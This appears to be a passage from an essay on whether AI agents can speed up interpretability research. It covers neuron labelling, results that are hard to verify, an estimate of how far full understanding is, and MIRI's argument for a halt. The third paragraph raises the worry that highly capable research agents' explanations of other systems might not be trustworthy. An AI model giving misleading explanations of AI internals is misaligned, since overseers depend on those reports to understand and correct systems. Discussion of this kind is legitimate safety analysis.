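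AI agents could help interpretability keep pace with AI development on some tasks. Labelling neurons is easy to divide among thousands of agents, and interpretability started with so few people that extra labour could make a large difference. Keeping pace is less likely on tasks whose results are hard to check, such as deciding whether an explanation has left out something dangerous. Agents can get better at AI development by trying things and measuring the results, but in interpretability some wrong explanations still score well.

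Researchers may also have very far to go. If Jacob Hilton is right that they understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, full understanding would require at least a 10,000-fold improvement, or a little over 13 doublings. That would take more than 13 years at one doubling a year, or more than three years at one every three months. Both estimates hold only if models stay the same size and researchers keep working toward full understanding, but Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team has turned mainly to more immediate problems.

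The timing of the extra labour favours MIRI's view. The most capable research agents will arrive shortly before or together with the systems that people most need to understand, and developers would have to decide whether to trust those agents' explanations too. Weaker agents that people have better reason to trust could do much of the routine work first, given enough time. A halt on building more capable AI would provide that time, since they could go on studying existing models.
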